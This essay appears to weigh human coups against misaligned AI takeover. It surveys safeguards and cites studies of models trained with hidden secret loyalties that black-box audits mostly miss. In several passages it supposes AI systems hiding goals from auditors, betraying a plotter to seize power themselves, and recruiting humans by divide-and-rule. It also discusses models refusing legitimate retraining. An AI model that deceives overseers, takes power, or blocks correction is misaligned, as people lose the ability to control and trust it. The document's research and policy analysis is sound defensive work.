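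A commenter argued that a human takeover might end the competition between AI developers that causes much of the danger of misaligned takeover. If human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and misaligned takeover nearly all of it, then making human takeover more likely would seem good to anyone who thinks misaligned takeover is more than 10% likely. On this argument, a coup might even be the best thing that could happen to humanity. The commenter noted in a footnote that this assumes human takeover would displace misaligned takeovers and takeover-free futures equally.

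The general condition is easy to derive. Let Lₕ be the loss from a human takeover and Lₘ the loss from a misaligned one, and count a future with no takeover as no loss. Suppose the probability of human takeover rises by a small amount d. Let s be the share of d that comes from futures in which misaligned AI would otherwise have taken over. The rest comes from futures with no takeover. Expected loss then rises by dLₕ because of the extra human takeovers, and falls by sdLₘ because of the misaligned takeovers they displace:

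change in expected loss = d(Lₕ − sLₘ)

The change is negative, meaning that the added probability of human takeover would do good on net, only if s is greater than Lₕ/Lₘ. If human takeover is a tenth as bad as misaligned takeover, more than a tenth of the displaced probability has to come from misaligned takeover.

Under the equal-displacement assumption, s is the chance of misaligned takeover among futures without a human takeover, which is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, in the worked example. When r for human takeover is 0.5, the ratio of losses is 0.36, well above s, so an extra coup is clearly harmful. When r is 0.95, the ratio is only 0.06, which is below s, so an extra coup is beneficial. If the assumption were right, a belief that human takeovers are recoverable could therefore imply that preventing them is harmful, rather than just less valuable.

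The threshold also depends on how good the futures without a takeover would be. If those futures lost 20% of their potential value on average for other reasons, a coup that replaced one of them would destroy less value. With r at 0.5, the required share would fall from 0.36 to about 0.17. That would help the commenter's case, but 0.11 would still be below the threshold.

### Which futures a coup would replace

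Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, called the objection a good point and agreed that much less danger of AI takeover would probably remain after a successful coup. The race within the country would be over. People would also have learned that AI systems able to seize a country had done so on one person's orders and then handed him the power, which suggests that alignment was working.

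He argued that this second point undermines the case for coups. A plotter has to trust his AI systems to seize power, and he cannot easily ask people to supervise them, because most people oppose the plot. Misaligned systems would have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for themselves. If the systems instead hand it to him, they were probably fairly well aligned, and a misaligned takeover was unlikely anyway. So successful human takeovers mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over.

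Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose plotters attempt 100 coups with AI systems capable of seizing power, and the systems are secretly misaligned in 30 of them. The misaligned systems keep power in 27 of those 30 cases, and the other 73 coups put a human in charge. Without the coups, misaligned systems would have taken over in 15 of the 30 cases. The attempts therefore produce 73 human takeovers and raise misaligned takeovers from 15 to 27, which makes s about −0.16. Coups cannot usefully pre-empt misaligned takeover if attempting them makes it more common.

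Even if all 30 misaligned systems would eventually have taken over without a coup, the coups would have prevented only three of those takeovers, and s would be about 0.04, still below the commenter's threshold of a tenth. But the result depends on how often misaligned systems betray the plotter. If they kept power in only ten of the 30 cases and would have taken over in all 30 without a coup, s would be about 0.22, which would support the commenter's argument.

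Another participant doubted that the remaining danger would be much lower after a coup. Reckless competition between countries might continue, and misaligned systems that had used a human to take over the United States might keep using him while they gathered more power. Almost nobody wants a coup, and some precautions against one, such as better security and alignment audits, would also protect against misaligned AI. A successful coup would be evidence that the world had neglected these precautions, in which case it had probably neglected basic alignment work too.

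On the international race, Finnveden replied that such a coup could succeed only if AI were already very capable. If the country also had a big lead, its new ruler could probably soon end the race, and his coup would suggest that he was willing to. Finnveden conceded that this argument fails if the race is close.

He thought the point about AI systems using a human ruler was partly a matter of definition. If the systems are almost certain to end up in control and keep the ruler only because he is convenient for international politics, one could call the result a human takeover or an AI takeover. By the earlier test, the ruler would be a figurehead if the systems ignored any order that threatened their plans. The label doesn't change how much danger a coup removes, but it does affect s. Counting the case as a human takeover that later becomes an AI takeover lowers s. Counting it as an AI takeover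 from the start leaves fewer successful human takeovers, and in those that remain, the systems really were obedient.

If a coup shows wider neglect of safety, misaligned takeover was already more likely, so the coup could displace more of that risk. But the plotter's own AI systems are also more likely to betray him. This second effect would probably be larger if betrayal is as easy as Finnveden expects.

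A reply defending Davidson's claim accepted that the claim assumed coup prevention would leave the risk of misaligned takeover unchanged. It gave several reasons to expect coup prevention to lower that risk:

- The possibility of human takeover makes developers race harder, since the winner could gain personal control over everyone and the losers could end up completely dominated.
- Misaligned AI could use a strategy of divide and rule, offering ambitious people more power while increasing its own influence. The reply compared this to the methods of the conquistadors. Rules against illegitimate power-seeking would leave AI with fewer people to recruit.
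- A plotter would do dangerous things to succeed. He might train systems to hide their loyalties and pass alignment audits dishonestly, put them into the army without proper safeguards, or carry out plans that he did not understand and nobody else had checked.

The argument about the plotter's actions is the most convincing of these, because those actions follow from what a secret coup requires. A system trained to deceive auditors about whom it serves could also use that skill against the plotter. The argument about racing is weaker. Companies and governments already have strong commercial and military reasons to race, so removing the chance of personal rule might slow them only a little.

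Two of the beliefs that would make a coup look beneficial also conflict with each other. If people recover from the human takeover after 20 years, competition over AI may begin again, and misaligned systems could take over then. Unless researchers had solved alignment in the meantime, the coup would only have postponed that danger. To end the danger for good, the ruler or his institutions might have to control AI development everywhere for a very long time, which would make his rule harder to undo. Anyone who assumes a high r for human takeover should therefore be careful about also assuming a high s.

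These effects can change priorities more than r does. The worked example set the value of preventing a human takeover at Lₕ, but with these effects included it is Lₕ − sLₘ. With s at −0.16, the break-even effort gap falls from 5.5 to about 4 when r is 0.5, and from 35 to about 9 when r is 0.95. When r is 0.95, almost three quarters of the benefit of preventing a human takeover comes from preventing misaligned takeovers. Someone who thinks every dictatorship would eventually fall could therefore still support work against coups because it helps prevent misaligned takeovers.

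Work against coups can also reduce the risk of misaligned AI takeover, but how much depends on when it stops a coup. A safeguard that deterred anyone from attempting a coup would prevent the dangerous training and hurried deployment involved, while a safeguard that defeated the plotter on the day would leave behind the AI systems he had trained to deceive everyone else. Finnveden therefore thought the effect on misaligned takeover would vary a great deal between measures. He wrote that anyone who considers human takeover only a tenth as bad as misaligned takeover has to be quite careful about that effect before concluding that a measure against coups is good overall.

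## Work that reduces both dangers and work that trades one for the other

Finnveden's warning about side effects applies to nearly every measure proposed against either danger. Most safeguards would help against both, because a misaligned AI and an ambitious executive would have to get past many of the same people. For example, both would need to hide a model's real aims from its inspectors, and both would gain from a robot army that takes all its orders from one source. The difficult choices are mostly about how many people should control the most capable systems.

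The table shows whether each measure would probably raise or lower the chance of each failure. These are judgements, since nobody has measured the effects.

| Measure | Misaligned takeover | Power concentration | Misuse | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | Down | Down | Slightly down | Auditors' access and independence |
| Security against tampering | Down | Down | Down | Whether it binds senior executives |
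| Transparency about capabilities and computing power | Down | Down | Mostly down | Who sees the sensitive details |
| Rules for government and military AI | Down | Down | Slightly down | Whether suppliers and commanders are independent |
| Training models to refuse power grabs | Unclear | Down | Down | Whether people can still correct the models |
| One centralised project | Probably down | Up | Down | Outside checks on the project |
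| Open weights | Unclear | Down | Up | How capable the published model is |
| A slowdown | Down | Unclear | Down | Who checks the enforcers |

### What an alignment audit can catch

An alignment audit looks for hidden objectives, whether a person planted them or the model picked them up by accident. If the auditors found one, the developer could stop before giving the model control of weapons or letting it build its successors. An audit does much less against ordinary misuse. It might find a backdoor, a phrase or situation that makes a model misbehave, but it wouldn't find a terrorist's plan to ask the model for help, because asking doesn't require any change to the model.

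Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced it, with a record of every change. Such records are more useful against planted loyalties than against accidental goals. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that an outsider who tampers with training has to go through access points that the defenders control, and leaves traces in logs, data or code. A strange goal that arises by accident leaves no such traces, because nobody tampered with the training. The records help less if the person planting the loyalty is a chief executive who also decides what the auditors may see.

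### How well auditors detect secret loyalties

The most direct test so far gave discouraging results. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an openly available model to secretly serve a particular politician. If a user had extreme views that could help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved normally. In test conversations that met these conditions, the main models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time.

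Lamerton and Roger then wrote test prompts for auditors who could study only what a model wrote and who began with different amounts of knowledge. Some knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, some knew that it might be loyal to someone, and some also knew what would trigger the loyalty. All three groups detected nothing in a total of 3,150 answers across five techniques and seven trained models. When auditors knew whom the model might serve, the best result was detection in 17% of answers, and most combinations of technique and model still detected nothing.

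A rate of 17% is still useful because the untrained models never produced a false positive in these tests, so one clear hit would be strong evidence. If the answers were independent, an auditor who asked 20 times would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one hit. It is harder to know whom to ask about. Lamerton and Roger suggest working through a list of suspects, but they warn that testing every suspect with every possible trigger would be impractical. For a coup, the list might be fairly short, because few people could both tamper with a leading company's models and hope to rule a country.

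They also used an automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models. It could not reliably tell trained models from untrained ones until they gave it both the politician and the trigger, and even then the results were hard to interpret. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main trained models, but similar behaviour appeared in 70% of audits of the smallest untrained model. An executive who had tampered with a model could cite false alarms like these in his defence.

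Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rated how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data came from the attacker, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were the attacker's. When only about 3% of the data came from the attacker, three conversations got the highest rating, and one was the attacker's. A single correct flag could be enough to start an investigation. But these counts are very small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade this kind of monitoring.

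In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, scepticism about AI regulation or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another AI to write many openings for the model to continue.

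These figures are averages over all 14 behaviours, so they do not give a detection rate for loyalties. The test was also easier than Lamerton and Roger's in some ways, because several of the behaviours showed up in ordinary conversation and allowing ten guesses made it easier to be right by chance. Results depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviours and learned to conceal them. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

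It is unclear which kind of auditing deserves the most investment. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that examining a model's internal workings can often reveal backdoors that questioning misses. In AuditBench, tools for examining internals helped with some models, but the AI investigator did best with tools for questioning. One of the internals tools made results worse overall by sending the investigator after false leads. This may be partly because the investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models and often used its tools badly. Human experts did better in an earlier exercise cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. According to Forethought, a team that could see only the model's outputs failed.

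All this research is also relevant to misaligned takeover. An auditor who cannot find a planted loyalty has little reason to expect to find accidental goals, which may be spread more widely through a model. A planted loyalty at least favours somebody in particular, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats this as a starting point for defenders. The paper also reports that one deployed frontier model regularly consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

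After developers find a secret loyalty in a model, they still have to recover from it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* includes the question of whether they could remove the loyalty. If they couldn't, they would need an earlier model that they still had reason to trust.

### Security against tampering

Banerjee and Aarne list four kinds of attacker who might tamper with a model: foreign states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorists. Many defences work against all of them. If several people must approve a new model before it goes into use, neither a dishonest engineer nor an AI agent that has taken over the engineer's account can replace it with an altered version. A developer can also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model and regularly check that the copy in use still matches. Strong security also makes it harder for criminals to steal a model or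 get access to a version that lacks the usual refusals.

These defences can prevent a coup only if they also apply to senior executives. Forethought suggests putting different teams in charge of different stages of training and having several people review all the code. Security measures can also concentrate power. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing up knowledge of how a company filters its training data, so that no single insider understands the whole process. But they note that this gives more power to the few researchers who know how the filters work.

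Good security would also make recovery easier. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence corrupting a popular coding assistant in 2028. The developer discovers this nine months later, when the assistant has written so much American software that nobody can tell safe code from sabotaged code. Companies and government agencies have to rewrite years of work. If the developer had kept trustworthy copies of earlier models, and users had kept logs of what the assistant wrote, they would have less to replace. The same copies and logs would help if the assistant turned out to be misaligned or loyal to an executive.

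### Who should know what companies have built

Forethought wants AI companies to report what their systems can do, including systems they use only internally, and who is using their computing power, how much, and for what. An inspector who noticed a large amount of computing power going to an unexplained project might uncover rogue AI agents or an executive secretly designing weapons. Early reports of a new hacking ability would also let hospitals and power companies prepare before criminals had it.

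Publishing everything would help attackers, so Forethought proposes giving the public an edited version and showing more to many of the company's employees, government officials, independent experts and legislators from all major parties. Including legislators matters because if companies reported only to the executive branch, a president who wanted to seize power would learn which systems to demand, and nobody outside his government would know that he had them.

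Forethought also suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This is riskier than ordinary reporting. A misaligned system could falsely accuse the people trying to correct it, and an honest one might mistake a military exercise for a plot. The risk would be smaller if an alert led only to a review by several people and the system could take no further action.

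### Rules for governments and armies

Forethought's rules for military AI, which call for several suppliers and no single commander, would also limit the damage from misalignment. A flaw in one company's training might affect only some military robots. A rogue system that impersonated a general would still need other officers to approve its orders, and the same requirement would make it harder for one officer to order a massacre. The protection would be much weaker if all the suppliers used one company's AI to design their products, because a planted loyalty or an accidental flaw in that AI could then reach every robot.

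Some safeguards that work in a company would not work in an army. By reviewing its records, a company can catch someone who needs many harmful answers from a model, but a single harmful act by a robot army could be catastrophic. Forethought therefore thinks militaries should not deploy robot armies until AI systems are far more robust than they are today.

Contracts between companies and governments could help, because neither side can change them alone. A company with the right to veto dangerous uses of its systems could restrain a president. But it would also have some influence over the army, so its chief executive would need restraining too.

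Forethought also wants AI systems to obey the law, but it admits that this rule is unclear when parties make contradictory legal claims. After a disputed election, for instance, two people might each claim to be the lawful commander.

### What companies promised in 2026

*OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes new principles in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opposes concentrating power in a few companies. Such a statement is useful for holding a company to account, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a way to stop its leaders.

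A White House accord from September 2026 is more specific. The leaders of six technology companies signed it, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could look for secret loyalties as well as accidental goals, and the committee could restrain a chief executive. But the accord is voluntary, and President Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it, who would be a poor check on the president.

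In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with daily access could notice a rogue group of agents, and they might also notice an executive using the best systems for a private project. If their terms let them examine only the models, not who uses them and why, they would help much more against misalignment and misuse than against power concentration.

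### Training models to refuse

Published documents on how models should behave already cover some power grabs. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, highlights a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic compares this refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, and says it applies even "if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

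OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) says the company will not allow people to use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. The strictest rules outrank instructions from users and developers, and even OpenAI's own messages to a running model. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey using a broader judgement of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. That is a reasonable worry about power concentration, since whoever wrote the judgement into widely used models would have a great deal of influence.

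Neither approach helps if the model does not recognise the power grab. Forethought points out that much of the preparation for a coup looks like lawful activity, such as lobbying or searching for software flaws, and that a pattern may be visible only across many conversations. It therefore wants companies to review usage logs as well as train models to refuse. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. This works well for a question about household chemicals, but is less useful when a head of state asks how to replace an electoral commission, because very few people are in a position to do that.

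The two companies also differ on the value of inaction. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of their strictest rules conflict. This is a sensible precaution against misaligned behaviour, but it could help one side in a coup, since small forces have seized governments when everyone else did nothing. If robots guarding a parliament stopped working whenever the law was unclear, a plotter with a few human soldiers might walk past them. The plotter's own forces might also stop if they used the same models.

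Anthropic tells Claude not to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. It also asks Claude to consider how reversible a harm is. A model that did this well would be especially wary of helping someone become impossible to remove from power.

The main objection to all such training is that a model willing to refuse its developer may be harder to correct. Developers can try to train a model to refuse to help with a coup without resisting shutdown, but that becomes harder when AI systems do most of the training of other AI systems. Suppose engineers discover that a model has a dangerous goal and ask a second model to help change it. To the second model, the request might look much like an order to plant a secret loyalty. If it refuses, the engineers lose their best tool for fixing the first model.

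One way to reduce this problem is to make the model's decision depend less on its own view of the engineers' motives. The model could help whenever several authorised people had approved the change and an auditor would see a record of it. A chief executive acting alone would fail that test, while engineers making an urgent repair could pass it quickly. The test would not stop a conspiracy that included all the approvers, but it would let people correct the model in ordinary cases. The company could also keep simpler retraining tools that do not need a model's consent.

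A refusal written into a company's document is also only as secure as the document. thezvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is much too early for Anthropic to make its constitution difficult to amend, because the document is an early attempt at very hard questions. A Lawfare article objects to the name "constitution", because a constitution normally limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and Anthropic's does not set out to do this.

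If a company's rules are easy to change, it can correct mistakes that might lead to misalignment, but its leaders can also remove any rule that constrains them. A reasonable compromise is to let the company change the rules quickly, as long as no one can change them alone and outsiders see every change.

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow its specification. So for now, the published rules are better evidence of what companies intend than of what their models would do in a coup.

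### One national project

Some people have called for the United States to combine its leading AI efforts into a single project. With no domestic rival, the project could spend more time on safety. It could also concentrate on protecting one set of models from spies, criminals and AI systems trying to copy themselves elsewhere.

Forethought worries about who could check such a project. Its staff might know far more than anyone else about how to plant and detect secret loyalties, and any AI systems they used to audit their own models might have secret loyalties too. With no competitors for customers, the project would have less reason to share its best systems. The government and the army would depend on it for all their AI, so one planted loyalty could affect every AI system they used.

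An accidental flaw could spread just as widely, so centralisation is less clearly helpful against misalignment than it first appears. It would reduce competition, giving developers more time to find hidden goals, but it would also prevent several companies with similar capabilities from using their systems to monitor one another.

Forethought would avoid centralisation unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If it was, courts and legislative committees should oversee the project, and several private companies could have licences to adapt and sell its systems. Allied countries could take part, as Britain and Canada did in the Quebec Agreement's joint committee on nuclear weapons. The government would have to set up these checks before the project pulled far ahead, because afterwards the project's leaders might be strong enough to refuse them.

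### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights has nearly the opposite effects. Nobody can keep exclusive access to a published model, and independent researchers can examine it. Lamerton and Roger and Sheshadri and colleagues all built their tests on models with published weights. But terrorists can use such a model too, and Esvelt's experiment suggests that they could remove its refusals cheaply. The effect on misaligned takeover is unclear, since more people could study the model's faults but more could also run it carelessly.

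Open weights also spread power less than one might expect. Running millions of copies of a model takes enormous computing power, which most people would still lack. A published model is of limited use against someone who has secretly kept a much better one.

Forethought suggests giving different people access to different AI capabilities. It would usually share strategic advice widely, because it is mostly beneficial and especially dangerous when only one side has it. Hacking capabilities would go first to the people who protect important systems. Weapons research would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it. This approach would avoid much of the danger of open weights while preventing one person from having sole access, but it would fail if everyone with access answered to the same ruler.

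### A slowdown and its enforcers

Slower AI development would give auditors time to improve their methods and legislatures time to write rules before AI could replace soldiers and officials. It would also delay more dangerous tools for misuse, though people could still misuse existing models. If the leading developer slowed more than its rivals, they could catch up, which would make it harder for one company to dominate but might restart the race later.

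Enforcement could create a new concentration of power. The officials in charge of MIRI's proposed off switch would know where most of the world's advanced chips were and could shut down other people's projects. If they secretly exempted a project of their own, they could get far ahead while everyone else's work was halted.

A slowdown that applied only to companies could leave a head of state with the most advanced AI in the world. Inspectors would therefore have to visit military and government sites as well as private ones, and they would have to answer to more than one government. Legislatures could require a public vote before any project was exempted from the slowdown, and courts could hear complaints that officials were using the rules against political opponents. Governments may resist such inspections more than they would resist regulating companies.

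### How recovery changes these choices

Centralisation looks better to someone who believes human takeovers are reversible. Suppose that a single national project would lower the chance of misaligned takeover from 10% to 7% but raise the chance of human takeover from 5% to 15%. Using the losses from the earlier worked example, the reduction in misaligned takeover would save about 2.6% of the future's value. If people would recover from half of all human takeovers, the added risk of human takeover would lose about 3.1%, so the project would do more harm than good. If they would recover from 95%, the loss would be only about 0.5%, and the project would do much more good than harm.

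This comparison holds the chance of recovery fixed, but the project would probably lower it. A usurper who captured the project would have the only advanced AI in the country, and nobody outside it could inspect his systems or build a rival to them. In the example, someone who starts 95% confident of recovery should still oppose the project if it would reduce that chance below about 71%. Checks that kept several companies and allied governments near the frontier would make a coup less likely and would also preserve some of the conditions that make confidence about recovery reasonable.

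Someone who thinks AI-backed rule would be permanent has reason to spread control of advanced AI among several groups, even if that means more racing and more misuse. How much more misuse is worth accepting depends on whether people would recover from that too. This matters particularly for open weights, because no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a government that still answers to voters can break up a national project or end a slowdown.
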